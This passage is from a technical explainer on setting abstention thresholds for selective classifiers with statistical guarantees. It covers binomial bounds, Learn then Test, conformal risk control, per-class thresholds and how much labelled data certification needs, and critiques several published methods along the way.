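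The average error can be within the limit even when many runs exceed it. With the product loss, the average class errors on the telescope data were 4.2% and 4.9%. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly half of the runs exceeded 5% in at least one class. For a class whose error has a standard deviation of 0.9 points across runs, the average would have to be about 3.5% for 95% of runs to stay below 5%. Since only one of the trained networks goes into use, the designer should record the averages along with how many runs exceeded a limit and in which class.

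## Setting the threshold with a guarantee on accepted inputs

After training a network, the designer must choose a threshold for its confidence score. The obvious way is to keep lowering the threshold while the selective risk on the calibration set stays within the limit $\varepsilon$. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) audited this practice on detectors of anomalous machine sounds and of AI-generated images. The resulting systems exceeded their declared error limit in 49–73% of cases.

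One reason is that a threshold can meet the limit on the calibration data by chance. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true selective risk at some threshold is 2%. If 100 calibration examples are accepted at that threshold, there is about a 40% chance that the system gets at most one wrong and so appears to meet the limit. With 1,000 accepted examples, the chance of appearing to meet it falls to about 1%.

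Trying every threshold makes the problem worse, because each one is another chance for the measured error to be low by luck. If the score is useless, the true selective risk is the same at every threshold, say 2%. The highest-scoring example still has a 98% chance of being classified correctly, and if it is, a threshold that accepts only that example has a measured error of zero.

### An exact bound for one threshold

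Suppose the designer fixes a threshold before seeing any calibration labels. It accepts $n$ calibration examples, and the system gets $k$ of them wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv bound the true selective risk by the number $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate is $b$, so $b$ is the error rate at which that probability is only $\delta$. This is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Over repeated calibration sets, it falls below the true error rate with probability at most $\delta$.

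If there are no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n=\delta$. Certifying a limit $\varepsilon$ then takes at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ accepted examples. With $\delta=0.05$, that is 299 examples for a 1% limit and 59 for a 5% limit. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors among accepted examples | Accepted examples needed for a 1% limit | For a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 |
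| 1 | 473 | 93 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 208 |

Rejected examples do not count, so a system with 20% coverage needs about 1,500 labelled inputs to get 299 accepted ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) offers a choice between this bound and a simpler one from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error rate. The simpler bound is a poor choice for strict limits because its margin stays the same however few errors there are. With $\delta = 0.05$, certifying an error rate of at most 1% would take 14,979 accepted examples, even with no errors among them.

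Both bounds assume that the examples are independent. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) wanted guarantees for a system that identifies molecules from their mass spectra. They calibrated it on half of 17,556 test spectra, but the full set comes from only 2,998 molecules, about six spectra each. A system that misidentifies a molecule from one spectrum is likely to misidentify it from another, so the spectra carry less information than the same number of independent examples, and the bound is too optimistic. Using one spectrum per molecule would avoid this but leave much less data.

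### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv turn the bound into an algorithm that they call selection with guaranteed risk:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration examples by score and try the threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the accepted examples and the errors among them, and compute the exact bound.
3. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, halfway to the end of the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
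4. Repeat until the range has been halved about $\log_2 m$ times.

With 5,000 calibration examples, the algorithm tests 13 thresholds. Any of the 13 bounds could fall below the true error rate by chance, so each uses $\delta/13$ in place of $\delta$, which keeps the probability that any of them fails to at most $\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, certifying a 1% error rate when no errors are observed then requires 554 accepted examples, compared with 299 for a single test.

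As printed, the algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and that threshold's bound, even if the bound is above the limit. A designer should instead keep the lowest tested threshold whose bound is within the limit.

Geifman and El-Yaniv report an ImageNet classifier that answers on almost 60% of the test images, with a guarantee that, with probability 99.9%, its error on the images it answers is at most 2%. An answer counted as correct if the true class was among the network's top five predictions.

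Their CIFAR-10 results cast some doubt on the 99.9% confidence level. With a 1% error limit, the network misclassified 31 of about 3,911 accepted calibration images, and they report a bound of 0.99%. But a system with a true error rate of 0.99% would make 31 or fewer errors about 12% of the time, so that bound has a confidence of about 88%. A bound with 99.9% confidence, corrected for 13 tests, should be about 1.5%. If they computed the ImageNet bound in the same way, its confidence is also lower than they report.

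The proof also has a gap. It treats the tested thresholds as fixed in advance, but the search picks each one using the results of earlier tests on the same labels.

### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, a general framework by Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues, avoids this gap if the designer fixes the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels. The candidates could be evenly spaced quantiles of the score on separate, unlabelled inputs. For each candidate, the designer tests the hypothesis that its selective risk is above the limit, and uses the candidate only if the test rejects it.

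Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give a version for selective classification. If candidate $j$ accepts $n_j$ calibration examples and the system gets $k_j$ of them wrong, the p-value is

$$p_j=P\big(\text{Bin}(n_j,\varepsilon)\le k_j\big),$$

the probability of so few errors if the selective risk were exactly at the limit. With $L$ candidates, each passes if $p_j\le\delta/L$. The system then uses the passing threshold with the highest coverage. This amounts to requiring that the exact bound, computed with $\delta/L$, be no higher than the limit.

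Suppose there are 20 candidates, the limit is 5% and $\delta=0.05$, so a p-value must be at most 0.0025. A candidate that accepts 400 examples passes with 8 errors ($p=0.0017$) and fails with 9 ($p=0.0042$). Comparing the measured error rate with the limit would allow 20 errors.

If the designer tests the candidate thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure, each test can use the full $\delta$. The procedure can return an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one passes its test, which has probability at most $\delta$. However, a very strict first threshold may accept too few examples to pass, and the procedure then stops at once. With a 5% error limit and $\delta=0.05$, the first candidate should accept well over 59 examples.

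Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a grid of $K$ thresholds fixed in advance, using $\delta/K$ for each. Their printed algorithm instead scans every observed calibration score and uses the full $\delta$ each time, so the guarantee does not apply to the algorithm as printed.

### Joint error on average

These methods give high-probability guarantees for the particular threshold that the designer deploys. A guarantee in expectation is weaker but needs less data. Conformal risk control provides a simple guarantee of this kind for joint error. It requires that the loss on each input lie between 0 and 1 and never rise as the threshold gets stricter (Angelopoulos, 2026, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*). Joint error qualifies because withholding an answer never adds an error.

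With $n$ calibration inputs, the designer takes the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{accepted errors}+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

For 1,000 calibration inputs and a 1% limit, this allows nine accepted errors. The numerator includes an extra 1 in case the next input is also an error.

If we knew the labels of all $n$ calibration inputs and the test input, we could choose the lowest threshold with at most $\varepsilon(n+1)$ accepted errors among them. The test input is equally likely to be any of these $n+1$ inputs, so the chance that it is accepted and misclassified is at most $\varepsilon$. The actual rule must meet the same condition whatever the test label is, so its threshold is at least as strict. A stricter threshold cannot increase joint error, so the rule also keeps joint error at or below $\varepsilon$.

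This guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In the example with nine permitted errors, if the scores are continuous, about 46% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true joint error is above 1%. Allowing only four errors would reduce this to about 3%. The average guarantee may be enough for a company that calibrates a separate system for each of several hundred clinics and cares about the total number of errors. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the same threshold for years needs the stricter limit.

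### Why selective risk is different

To apply the same approach to selective risk, we need a loss for each input, and the linear form of the selective limit supplies one. Let $e$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $a$ be 1 if the system accepts the input and 0 otherwise. The limit is then

$$E\big[(e-\varepsilon)\,a\big]\le 0.$$

A rejected input contributes 0, an accepted right answer contributes $-\varepsilon$, and an accepted wrong answer contributes $1-\varepsilon$. Rejecting a wrong answer lowers the total, but rejecting a right answer raises it, so the loss is non-monotone and the last step of the proof for joint error fails.

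The running total for a 20% limit shows the effect. Each right answer subtracts 0.2, and each wrong one adds 0.8.

| Accepted examples | Errors so far | Measured selective risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% | −1.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | −0.2 |
| 7 | 2 | 28.6% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.0 |
| 15 | 2 | 13.3% | −1.0 |

As the threshold changes, the measured risk is within the limit, then above it, then within it again. A designer looking for the lowest threshold with measured risk within the limit therefore has to check every one, and a single calibration example can move the result far down the list of thresholds.

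A guarantee on selective risk that averages over calibration sets also gives more weight to the sets that lead to high coverage. Suppose half of all calibration sets give a system that answers 80% of inputs with 3% error, and the other half give one that answers 20% with 13% error. The combined error rate among accepted inputs is 5%. A 5% guarantee in expectation therefore holds, even though half of the deployed systems have a selective risk of 13%.

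### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with a stability condition, which compares the threshold rule run on all $n+1$ examples, including the test input, with the same rule run with each example left out in turn. If leaving an example out raises the loss on that example by at most $\beta$ on average, then the expected loss of the real rule, which is run without the test input, exceeds that of the full-data rule by at most $\beta$. The designer can compensate by running the rule with a limit of $\varepsilon-\beta$.

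For selective classification, he proves that

$$\beta\le\frac{2\max(\varepsilon,1-\varepsilon)\,E[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the sorted list that the threshold moves when one example is removed. With a 10% limit and 1,000 examples, an average $K$ of 10 gives a bound of 0.018. If the score ranks the inputs well, the measured error rate crosses the limit once and keeps rising, so the threshold hardly moves. If the error rate stays close to the limit over a long stretch of the list, one example can make a large difference.

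$E[K]$ is not known in advance, so Angelopoulos suggests estimating the correction with the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the calibration data with replacement and averages the change in loss. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among accepted answers, the estimated correction was 0.006. Average accuracy over 100 resamplings was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test, with $\delta=0.1$, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between resamplings.

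The correction is small, but it applies to the loss $(e-\varepsilon)\,a$ rather than directly to selective risk. Wang and colleagues show that an excess of $\beta$ in this loss can raise selective risk by $\beta/\phi$, where $\phi$ is coverage. An excess of 0.006 could therefore raise selective risk by one percentage point at 60% coverage and by six points at 10% coverage. The bootstrap estimate also has no general finite-sample guarantee, so although the corrected rule works well in this experiment, it does not guarantee a limit on selective risk.

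### LEC and a counterexample

*LEC*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, aimed to control selective risk in expectation without the drawbacks of upper confidence bounds. Its algorithm checks every calibration score and picks the lowest threshold at which the running total is at most −1. If no threshold qualifies, it abstains on every input. In the table above, it would accept 15 examples. The paper reports that the observed error rate stayed below the target on several sets of text and image questions. It also reports using *LEC* to route questions between two models, which in favourable cases gave more accepted correct answers than one model alone.

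Wang and colleagues, who include LEC's first author, later published a case in which the guarantee fails. The system is right on the most confident 10% of inputs, wrong on the next 10%, right on the next 40% and wrong on the last 40%. With a 20% limit, the true selective risk is acceptable only at coverage up to 12.5% or between 50% and 62.5%.

With 25 calibration examples, LEC abstains on everything for about 54% of calibration sets. For the rest, it accepts 56% of inputs on average. Some of these sets contain few examples from the bad second band, which makes the system look safer than it is, so the scan goes too far into the last band. Wang and colleagues summed exactly over all 3,276 possible ways to divide 25 examples among the four bands and found an error rate of 20.8% among accepted inputs.

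The excess is small, and the researchers found this case in a search of 33 combinations of distribution and sample size. But one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee for every distribution. The mistake in the original proof was to treat the test input as interchangeable with the calibration inputs, even though LEC had fitted the threshold to the calibration inputs alone.

LEC also missed its target on real questions. Wang and colleagues tested it on three question sets with four language models and five error limits, using 100 random splits of the data for each of the 60 combinations. The overall error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 21 combinations, mostly by small amounts. But on trivia questions with a 5% limit, one model answered 2.6% of the questions and got 7.3% of those answers wrong.

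### The repair, compared with Learn then Test

Wang and colleagues repair LEC by restricting its search. They first use separate labelled data to certify a safe starting threshold, called an anchor. The anchor's margin $\eta$ is its coverage times the gap between the risk limit and its selective risk. The final threshold may then accept at most $h$ more calibration examples than the anchor does. Even if the model were wrong on every input between the anchor and the final threshold, the added loss would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)h/(n+1)$. The designer chooses $h$ to keep this bound below $\eta$, with a small allowance for the chance that the calibration data reject the anchor.

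In one of their runs, the limit was 20%, the certified margin was 0.0806 and the calibration set had 2,738 questions, which allowed 275 examples beyond the anchor. The resulting guarantee is an unusual mixture of a high-probability bound and an average. With probability 95% over the data used to certify the anchor, the selective risk averaged over calibration sets is within the limit, but the risk at an individual threshold can exceed it.

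The table compares the methods for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives coverage and then selective risk.

| Questions | Limit | LEC | Repaired LEC | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 20% | 99.96%, 16.0% | 77.5%, 7.8% | 99.9%, 16.0% |
| School science | 5% | 99.6%, 4.5% | 78.9%, 0.9% | 94.8%, 2.8% |
| Trivia | 10% | 38.7%, 10.2% | 0%, undefined | 29.2%, 7.6% |

In the first row, the model was wrong on 16% of all questions, so it could have answered every one without exceeding the error limit. The repaired rule still abstained on more than a fifth of them because it allows for the worst case beyond the anchor.

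Learn then Test answered more questions than the repaired rule in 51 of the 60 combinations. In three others, neither method answered any. In the remaining six, both answered more than 99.5%, and the repaired rule was ahead by at most about a quarter of a percentage point. Learn then Test also kept the observed error rate below the limit in every combination where it answered any questions. The counts were the same when it used only the calibration labels, which were fewer than half of the labels the repaired rule needed.

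Learn then Test also gives the stronger guarantee, since it covers the threshold actually deployed. A designer who must limit selective risk for one system therefore has little reason to use the repaired rule. The uncorrected stability method is still worth using when coverage is valuable and a small excess over the risk limit is acceptable.

### Choosing coverage first

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid the non-monotone loss by splitting the problem into two steps. The designer first chooses the acceptance threshold to reach a required coverage, say 70%. For each accepted input, the system then gives a set of possible labels instead of one answer, and conformal risk control determines how large the sets must be. Adding labels to a set never makes it less likely to contain the true one, so the loss in this second step is monotone.

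The first step has to treat the test input and the calibration inputs alike. One version therefore includes the test input when it computes the 70% cut-off, and repeats the calculation for every new input. Another version needs less computation because it reuses the calibration thresholds, but it gives a high-probability guarantee instead.

The published rule for the second step rounds the permitted number of errors up. With 100 accepted calibration examples and a 5% limit, it allows five sets to miss the true label, whereas conformal risk control allows four. Rounding down restores the guarantee. Even with this correction, the method limits how often a set misses the true label, so it does not replace a limit on selective risk when an application needs a single answer for each accepted input.

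### Certifying coverage as well

Learn then Test can satisfy its guarantee even if it returns no threshold, or one that accepts very few inputs. A specification can rule out both outcomes by also requiring a minimum coverage.

The designer can use the same binomial calculation to find a lower bound on coverage, which requires no labels. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts 300 of 1,000 inputs, the 95% lower bound on its coverage is about 27.6%. The threshold would have to accept at least 325 to certify coverage of at least 30%. To certify both coverage and error when choosing one of $L$ candidates, the designer can allow each candidate's two tests an error probability of $\delta/(2L)$ each and choose only among candidates that pass both.

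In *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, Yu and Liu (2026) develop a more general version. It limits selective risk, guarantees a minimum coverage and gives a lower bound on utility, which is the value of the accepted answers minus a penalty for abstentions. It also works for losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of an image's pixels that a system mislabels.

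For such losses, a simple approach is to bound the average of $(\text{loss}-\varepsilon)\,a$ with Hoeffding's inequality and divide by coverage, which gives a margin inversely proportional to the minimum coverage. Yu and Liu use a bound that depends on the variance, which is small when the system accepts few inputs. Their margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the minimum coverage. Lowering the minimum coverage from 50% to 5% makes the first margin ten times as large but the second only about three times as large.

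On COCO, a set of street and household photographs, their certificate allowed coverage 22 percentage points higher than the Hoeffding bound did. On ADE20K, another image collection, each output was scored as either right or wrong, and a Hoeffding bound on each threshold pair did better. For right-or-wrong answers, the exact binomial bound already adapts to the number of accepted examples and their error rate, so the simple pair of tests is a good starting point.

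### When no threshold passes

If no candidate passes, the system should abstain on everything until the designer finds out why. Yu and Liu's algorithm returns "INFEASIBLE" in this case. Dong and Shinnou's algorithm reports that the risk level is unattainable, but this doesn't follow, since a safe threshold may exist and there may be too little data to prove it safe.

The designer should first check how many examples each candidate threshold accepted. With a 5% error limit and $\delta=0.05$ split equally among 20 candidates, a candidate needs at least 117 accepted examples to pass, even if every answer is right. Testing fewer candidates would lower this minimum, and collecting more labeled examples would make it easier to reach.

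If a candidate accepted enough examples and its measured error is below the limit, more labels may still help it pass. The number needed depends on how close the true error is to the limit. For a 1% limit and a single test at 95% confidence, a system with a true selective risk of 0.5% has about an even chance of passing with 1,000 accepted examples. A system with a true selective risk of 0.8% needs about 7,000 for the same chance.

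If the measured error is well above the limit at every threshold that accepts a reasonable number of examples, the designer needs a better classifier or score, because more labels will not help. If the labels are so noisy that no input has a pointwise error below the limit, a better classifier or score will not help either, and the only options are cleaner labels, more informative inputs or a looser limit.

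The designer should not keep testing until a threshold passes. With 20 independent attempts at $\delta=0.05$ each, the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes can reach 64%. A designer who expects to need a second attempt can split $\delta$ in advance, using 0.025 for each. A looser limit chosen after seeing the results needs fresh calibration data.

A pass also does not mean that the system is safe with 95% probability. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system that is wrong on 40% of inputs at every level of confidence, when the limit is 20%. It will very occasionally pass by luck, and the certificate is wrong every time it does. The guarantee limits how often this happens, but someone who sees only the systems that passed cannot tell from the certificate what share of them are unsafe.

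## Setting thresholds with a guarantee for each class

Class error is easier to guarantee than selective risk. Raising a class's threshold never reduces the share of that class outside its candidate region, so the measured class error crosses its limit at most once. The designer can set each threshold from that class's own calibration examples, without a search.

### A quantile within each class

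The usual method is class-conditional conformal prediction. Let $p_k(x)$ be the network's output for class $k$, and let $n_k$ be the number of calibration examples of that class. The designer sorts the values of $p_k$ on those examples from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

$$j=\lfloor \alpha\,(n_k+1)\rfloor$$

as the threshold $t_k$. For a new input, the prediction set $H(x)$ contains every label $k$ with $p_k(x)\ge t_k$. With 200 positives and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold for "positive" is the tenth-lowest output.

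To see why this works, suppose the next input also belongs to class $k$. It comes from the same distribution as the $n_k$ calibration examples, so its output is equally likely to take any of the $n_k+1$ positions in the combined order. It falls below $t_k$ only if it takes one of the lowest $j$ positions. Therefore

$$P(k\notin H(X)\mid Y=k)\ \le\ \frac{j}{n_k+1}\ \le\ \alpha .$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a more general result for groups defined by the class, the input or both. A hospital network could use this result to set a threshold for each class at each site.

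The argument relies only on comparisons between inputs of the same class, so class frequencies in the calibration set can differ from those in deployment. For example, a hospital can add cancer cases from its archive, provided they resemble the cancer cases the system will be used on.

### From label sets to abstention

The label sets define a selective classifier if the system answers when the set contains exactly one label and abstains when it contains several. Suppose the true class is $k$ and the system wrongly answers $j$. The set was then $\{j\}$, which does not contain $k$. Every wrong answer therefore requires that the true label was left out, so

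$$E_k\ \le\ P(k\notin H(X)\mid Y=k)\ \le\ \alpha .$$

This holds even if the system uses an ordinary classifier to answer when the set is empty, since an empty set also leaves out the true label. With three or more classes, the class error may be well below $\alpha$, because a set with two wrong labels leads to an abstention.

Like a joint limit, this guarantee allows selective risk to reach $\alpha/\phi$, where $\phi$ is coverage. With 5% limits and 20% coverage, selective risk can reach 25%. In the worst case, every answer is wrong. Suppose a network is confidently wrong on 5% of each of two classes and gives every other input a probability of one half. Thresholds that leave out 5% of each class make the system abstain on all the uncertain inputs and answer only the ones it gets wrong. Both class errors are then 5%, coverage is 5% and selective risk is 100%.

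### Nineteen examples or fifty-nine

The position $j$ must be at least 1, which requires $n_k\ge 1/\alpha-1$. At a 5% limit, a class therefore needs 19 calibration examples, or about 1,900 labelled inputs if it makes up 1% of the data. With fewer, the only safe choice is to include its label in every set. (The formula printed by Sadinle and colleagues uses the class's lowest output instead. With nine examples, this leaves out 10% of new members on average.)

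If one class has too few examples, its label appears in every set, so the selective classifier can never answer with any other label. If two classes have too few examples, every set contains at least two labels and the classifier abstains on every input.

With 19 examples, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The share of the class left out varies between sets, following a beta distribution with parameters $j$ and $n_k+1-j$. It exceeds the 5% limit for 38% of calibration sets and exceeds 10% for 14% of them. With 200 examples, the share still exceeds 5% for about 45% of calibration sets, but usually by less because more examples narrow the spread.

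Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, present an algorithm that limits the error of one class with high probability. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The resulting classifier labels every input, but a designer can run the algorithm separately for each of two classes to get a candidate region for each, then abstain where the regions overlap.

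The algorithm chooses a stricter position in the sorted list. The share left out exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $j$ calibration examples fall in the lowest $\alpha$ of the class's distribution. The designer therefore takes the largest $j$ for which

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n_k,\alpha)\le j-1\big)\le\delta .$$

With 200 examples and $\alpha=\delta=0.05$, this is the fifth-lowest output instead of the tenth. Even $j=1$ works only if $(1-\alpha)^{n_k}\le\delta$, which takes 59 examples. (Two other minimums in the paper are swapped. A 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 examples, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45.)

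Fifty-nine is also the number of accepted examples needed to certify a 5% selective risk when none of the answers is wrong. Here the class's rejected examples count too, and the guarantee does not require the system to make no errors. With 59 examples, the lowest output is always a valid threshold, however poor the network is, but a poor network will abstain more often.

Tong and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, drawn from the two bell curves used earlier, centred at 0 and 2. When they chose the threshold that kept the measured error for negatives within 5%, the true error was within that limit in only about half of the datasets. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true error within the limit in at least 95% of the datasets.

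The next table shows how much abstention the guarantee requires for the same bell curves when each class has a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The last two columns assume that each threshold equals its median over calibration sets.

| Calibration examples per class | Threshold | Class error | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | lowest output | 1.2% | 59% |
| 200 | 5th lowest | 2.3% | 47% |
| 500 | 17th lowest | 3.3% | 40% |
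| 1,000 | 39th lowest | 3.9% | 37% |
| Unlimited | exact 5% quantile | 5% | 31% |

The minimum sample is enough for a guarantee but may not give a useful system. If a class makes up 1% of inputs, about 5,900 labelled inputs will yield 59 examples of it on average, and about 7,200 are needed for a 95% chance of at least 59.

A small class restricts the error limits that the umbrella algorithm can guarantee. In a dataset on state-led mass killings, only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded the onset of a mass killing. The algorithm uses half of the rare class for training and half to set the threshold. With 30 observations for the threshold, the strictest limit on missed onsets it can guarantee at 90% confidence is 7.4%. Tong and colleagues suggested a limit of 20% if the false-alarm rate was to stay below 40%.

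### All the limits at once

For 95% confidence that all $K$ limits hold, the designer can use $\delta/K$ for each class, as when testing several thresholds. The smallest usable sample then rises with the logarithm of $K$:

| Number of classes | Examples per class, 5% limits | Examples per class, 1% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 2 | 72 | 368 |
| 10 | 104 | 528 |
| 100 | 149 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 986 |

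Going from one class to a thousand only about triples the number of examples needed per class, but the total still grows to at least 194,000 with 5% limits. A guarantee in expectation needs no correction for the number of classes, because it applies to each class's average separately.

### Searching for limits on accepted class error

The thresholds for accepted class error depend on each other, so SCRIB, the method of Lin and colleagues, searches for them together. It minimizes

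$$\hat A+\sum_k\lambda_k\,\max\big(0,\ \hat A_k-\varepsilon_k\big)^2,$$

where $\hat A$ is the measured share of inputs with more than one label, $\hat A_k$ is the measured accepted class error and $\varepsilon_k$ is its limit.

The search starts from random thresholds. For each class in turn, it tries every value the network gave for that class on the calibration set while holding the other thresholds fixed. It then makes the single change that lowers the loss most, and repeats until no change helps. Lin and colleagues run the search ten times and keep the best result.

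They set every $\lambda_k$ to 10,000. An excess of one percentage point then adds as much to the loss as abstaining on every input. An excess of a tenth of a point adds only as much as abstaining on another 1% of inputs, so the search may accept small violations.

The medical experiments support using separate thresholds. With the same loss but one threshold for all classes, the error among accepted inputs in each class exceeded its target by an average of 16.3 percentage points on the Sleep-EDF recordings, compared with 0.9 for SCRIB's separate thresholds. On heart rhythms, the excesses were 7.7 and 0.9 points. Lin and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so 30-second segments from one sleeper could be in both the calibration and test sets. That probably makes the thresholds look more reliable than they would be for new patients.

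Lin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of thresholds, SCRIB's measured class risk equals the true risk on average. The theorem does not cover the thresholds SCRIB chooses, because it selects them for their low measured risks on the same data. Their probability bound also limits the chance of overestimating the true risk, whereas a safety guarantee must limit the chance of underestimating it.

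A designer can add a guarantee by searching for thresholds on one part of the calibration data and testing them on another, with an exact binomial test on the accepted examples in each class. If a class makes up 1% of inputs and the system accepts half of those, the test alone requires about 11,800 labelled inputs to get the 59 accepted examples needed for a 5% limit.

The chest X-ray dataset was too small to guarantee an error limit for each class. Certifying a 10% limit for all four classes, with 95% confidence overall, would take at least 42 accepted images per class. Only 34 COVID-19 images remained after training, and these had to be split between calibration and testing.

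### Sharing data between classes

With hundreds of classes, some will almost always have too few examples to set their own thresholds reliably. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows why a single threshold for all classes is not a good substitute. On ImageNet, prediction sets built with a single threshold contained the true label for 89.8% of images, close to the 90% target, but for only 50.8% of water jugs, compared with 99.2% of flamingos.

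Their alternative pools classes whose scores behave alike:

1. Divide the calibration data into two parts.
2. In the first part, describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
3. Group classes with similar quantiles, using k-means clustering.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold for each group from all its examples.

Classes with too few examples to place in a group get the threshold computed from all classes together.

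The table compares the three approaches at a 90% target. The first figure in each cell is the average gap between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. The second is the average number of labels per prediction set.

| Data, average examples per class | One threshold | One per class | Pooled classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
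| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0, 3.2 | 4.8, 55.3 | 5.3, 3.8 |

The sets contain 354 labels because a 10% limit requires at least nine examples per class. When classes have ten examples on average, about a third of the thousand classes have fewer than nine by chance, and their labels go into every set. A selective classifier built from these sets would never answer. Even with an average of 20 examples, about two classes would fall short, and the classifier would still never answer. On iNaturalist, where some classes are much rarer than others, the sets still contain 55 labels with an average of 75 examples per class.

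Pooling classes solves this problem but guarantees only the average error within a group, so under a 10% limit one class could have an error rate of 1% and another of equal size 19%. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the score distributions in a group differ by at most $\epsilon$ at any point, each class's error is at most $\alpha+\epsilon$. But estimating $\epsilon$ for a rare class requires more examples of that class than the designer has.

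Based on these experiments, they recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten examples, pooling when classes average about 20 to 75 examples, and separate thresholds when even the rarest class has about 100. These figures are for a 10% limit, and a stricter limit requires more examples.

Designers can also group classes by a known hierarchy, such as species within a genus. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) finds that grouping by score distribution suits conformal prediction better, while a hierarchy is easier to interpret. Both methods still require dividing the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that this is harder when rare classes are scarce in the training, calibration and test data.

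Two later methods avoid dividing the data so finely. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, take a weighted average of a class's own threshold and the threshold for all classes. They tested this on collections of plant and wildlife photographs with 1,081 and 8,142 classes. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, use the weights in the network's last layer to predict how far a class's threshold should differ from the overall one, so even a class with no calibration examples gets its own threshold. The method still improved results when only 100 of 1,000 classes had labelled calibration examples.

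Both methods guarantee only that the sets contain the true label for a stated share of all inputs. For a selective classifier, this guarantee limits joint error. The methods may reduce the error of a rare class, but they do not meet a specification that requires a guarantee for that class.

### Will the data produce a certificate?

A valid test may fail to certify a safe system if there is too little data. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance of success before anyone collects the certification data. They divide inputs into reporting units, such as types of request, and limit the selective risk within each one.

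Suppose a unit with $n$ accepted examples passes the exact binomial test with at most $e^*$ errors. If its true selective risk is $r$, its chance of passing is

$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n,r)\le e^*\big).$$

For a 10% limit and a true risk of 5%, 179 accepted examples allow 11 errors and give one unit an 80% chance of passing. With more units, each test must be stricter to keep 95% confidence overall:

| Reporting units | Accepted examples per unit | Total |
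|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The number of accepted examples required per unit depends much more on the gap between the true risk and the limit than on the correction for many units. With 50 units, it rises from 450 to 13,407 when the true risk rises from 5% to 9%. A designer with a fixed labelling budget may therefore gain more from a better classifier or a stricter threshold than from using fewer units.

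In the tests on routing users' requests, the units were groups of predicted classes, because the predicted class is available when the system selects a threshold and the true class is not. The certificates therefore limit a version of the error per predicted class, and a unit can pass even if the system misses most members of some true class.

Merging units makes certificates easier to obtain, so Priye and colleagues looked for the merges that would certify the most inputs. In simulations with known error rates, the best merges gave coverage 15.7 percentage points higher than merges that only balanced the number of examples in each unit. When they had to estimate the error rates from data, the gain fell to 0.5 points, because the search tended to select merges that looked good by chance. Using one part of the planning data to propose merges and another to choose among them raised the average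 gain to 6.0 points, but the median gain was only about 0.1 points.

If a designer merges two unrelated types of request, the certificate applies only to their combined error, and one type may still have a high error. However, allowing merges only within the same scenario reduced coverage by 17 to 25 points on one set of requests. A unit that the specification names should still stay separate, even if it ends up without a certificate.

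Requiring separate certificates reduced coverage by different amounts in different applications. With a 10% limit, a skin-lesion classifier could answer 52% of inputs under one overall certificate and 46% when each of seven units needed its own. For a film recommender, coverage fell from 32% to 4% when 18 genres needed separate certificates. A designer can recover some coverage by giving a larger share of $\delta$ to units that are close to passing, as long as they fix the shares before using the certification data. In simulations, this raised coverage by 1.1 points on average when the researchers had to estimate the error rates.

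### Falling back to a broader group

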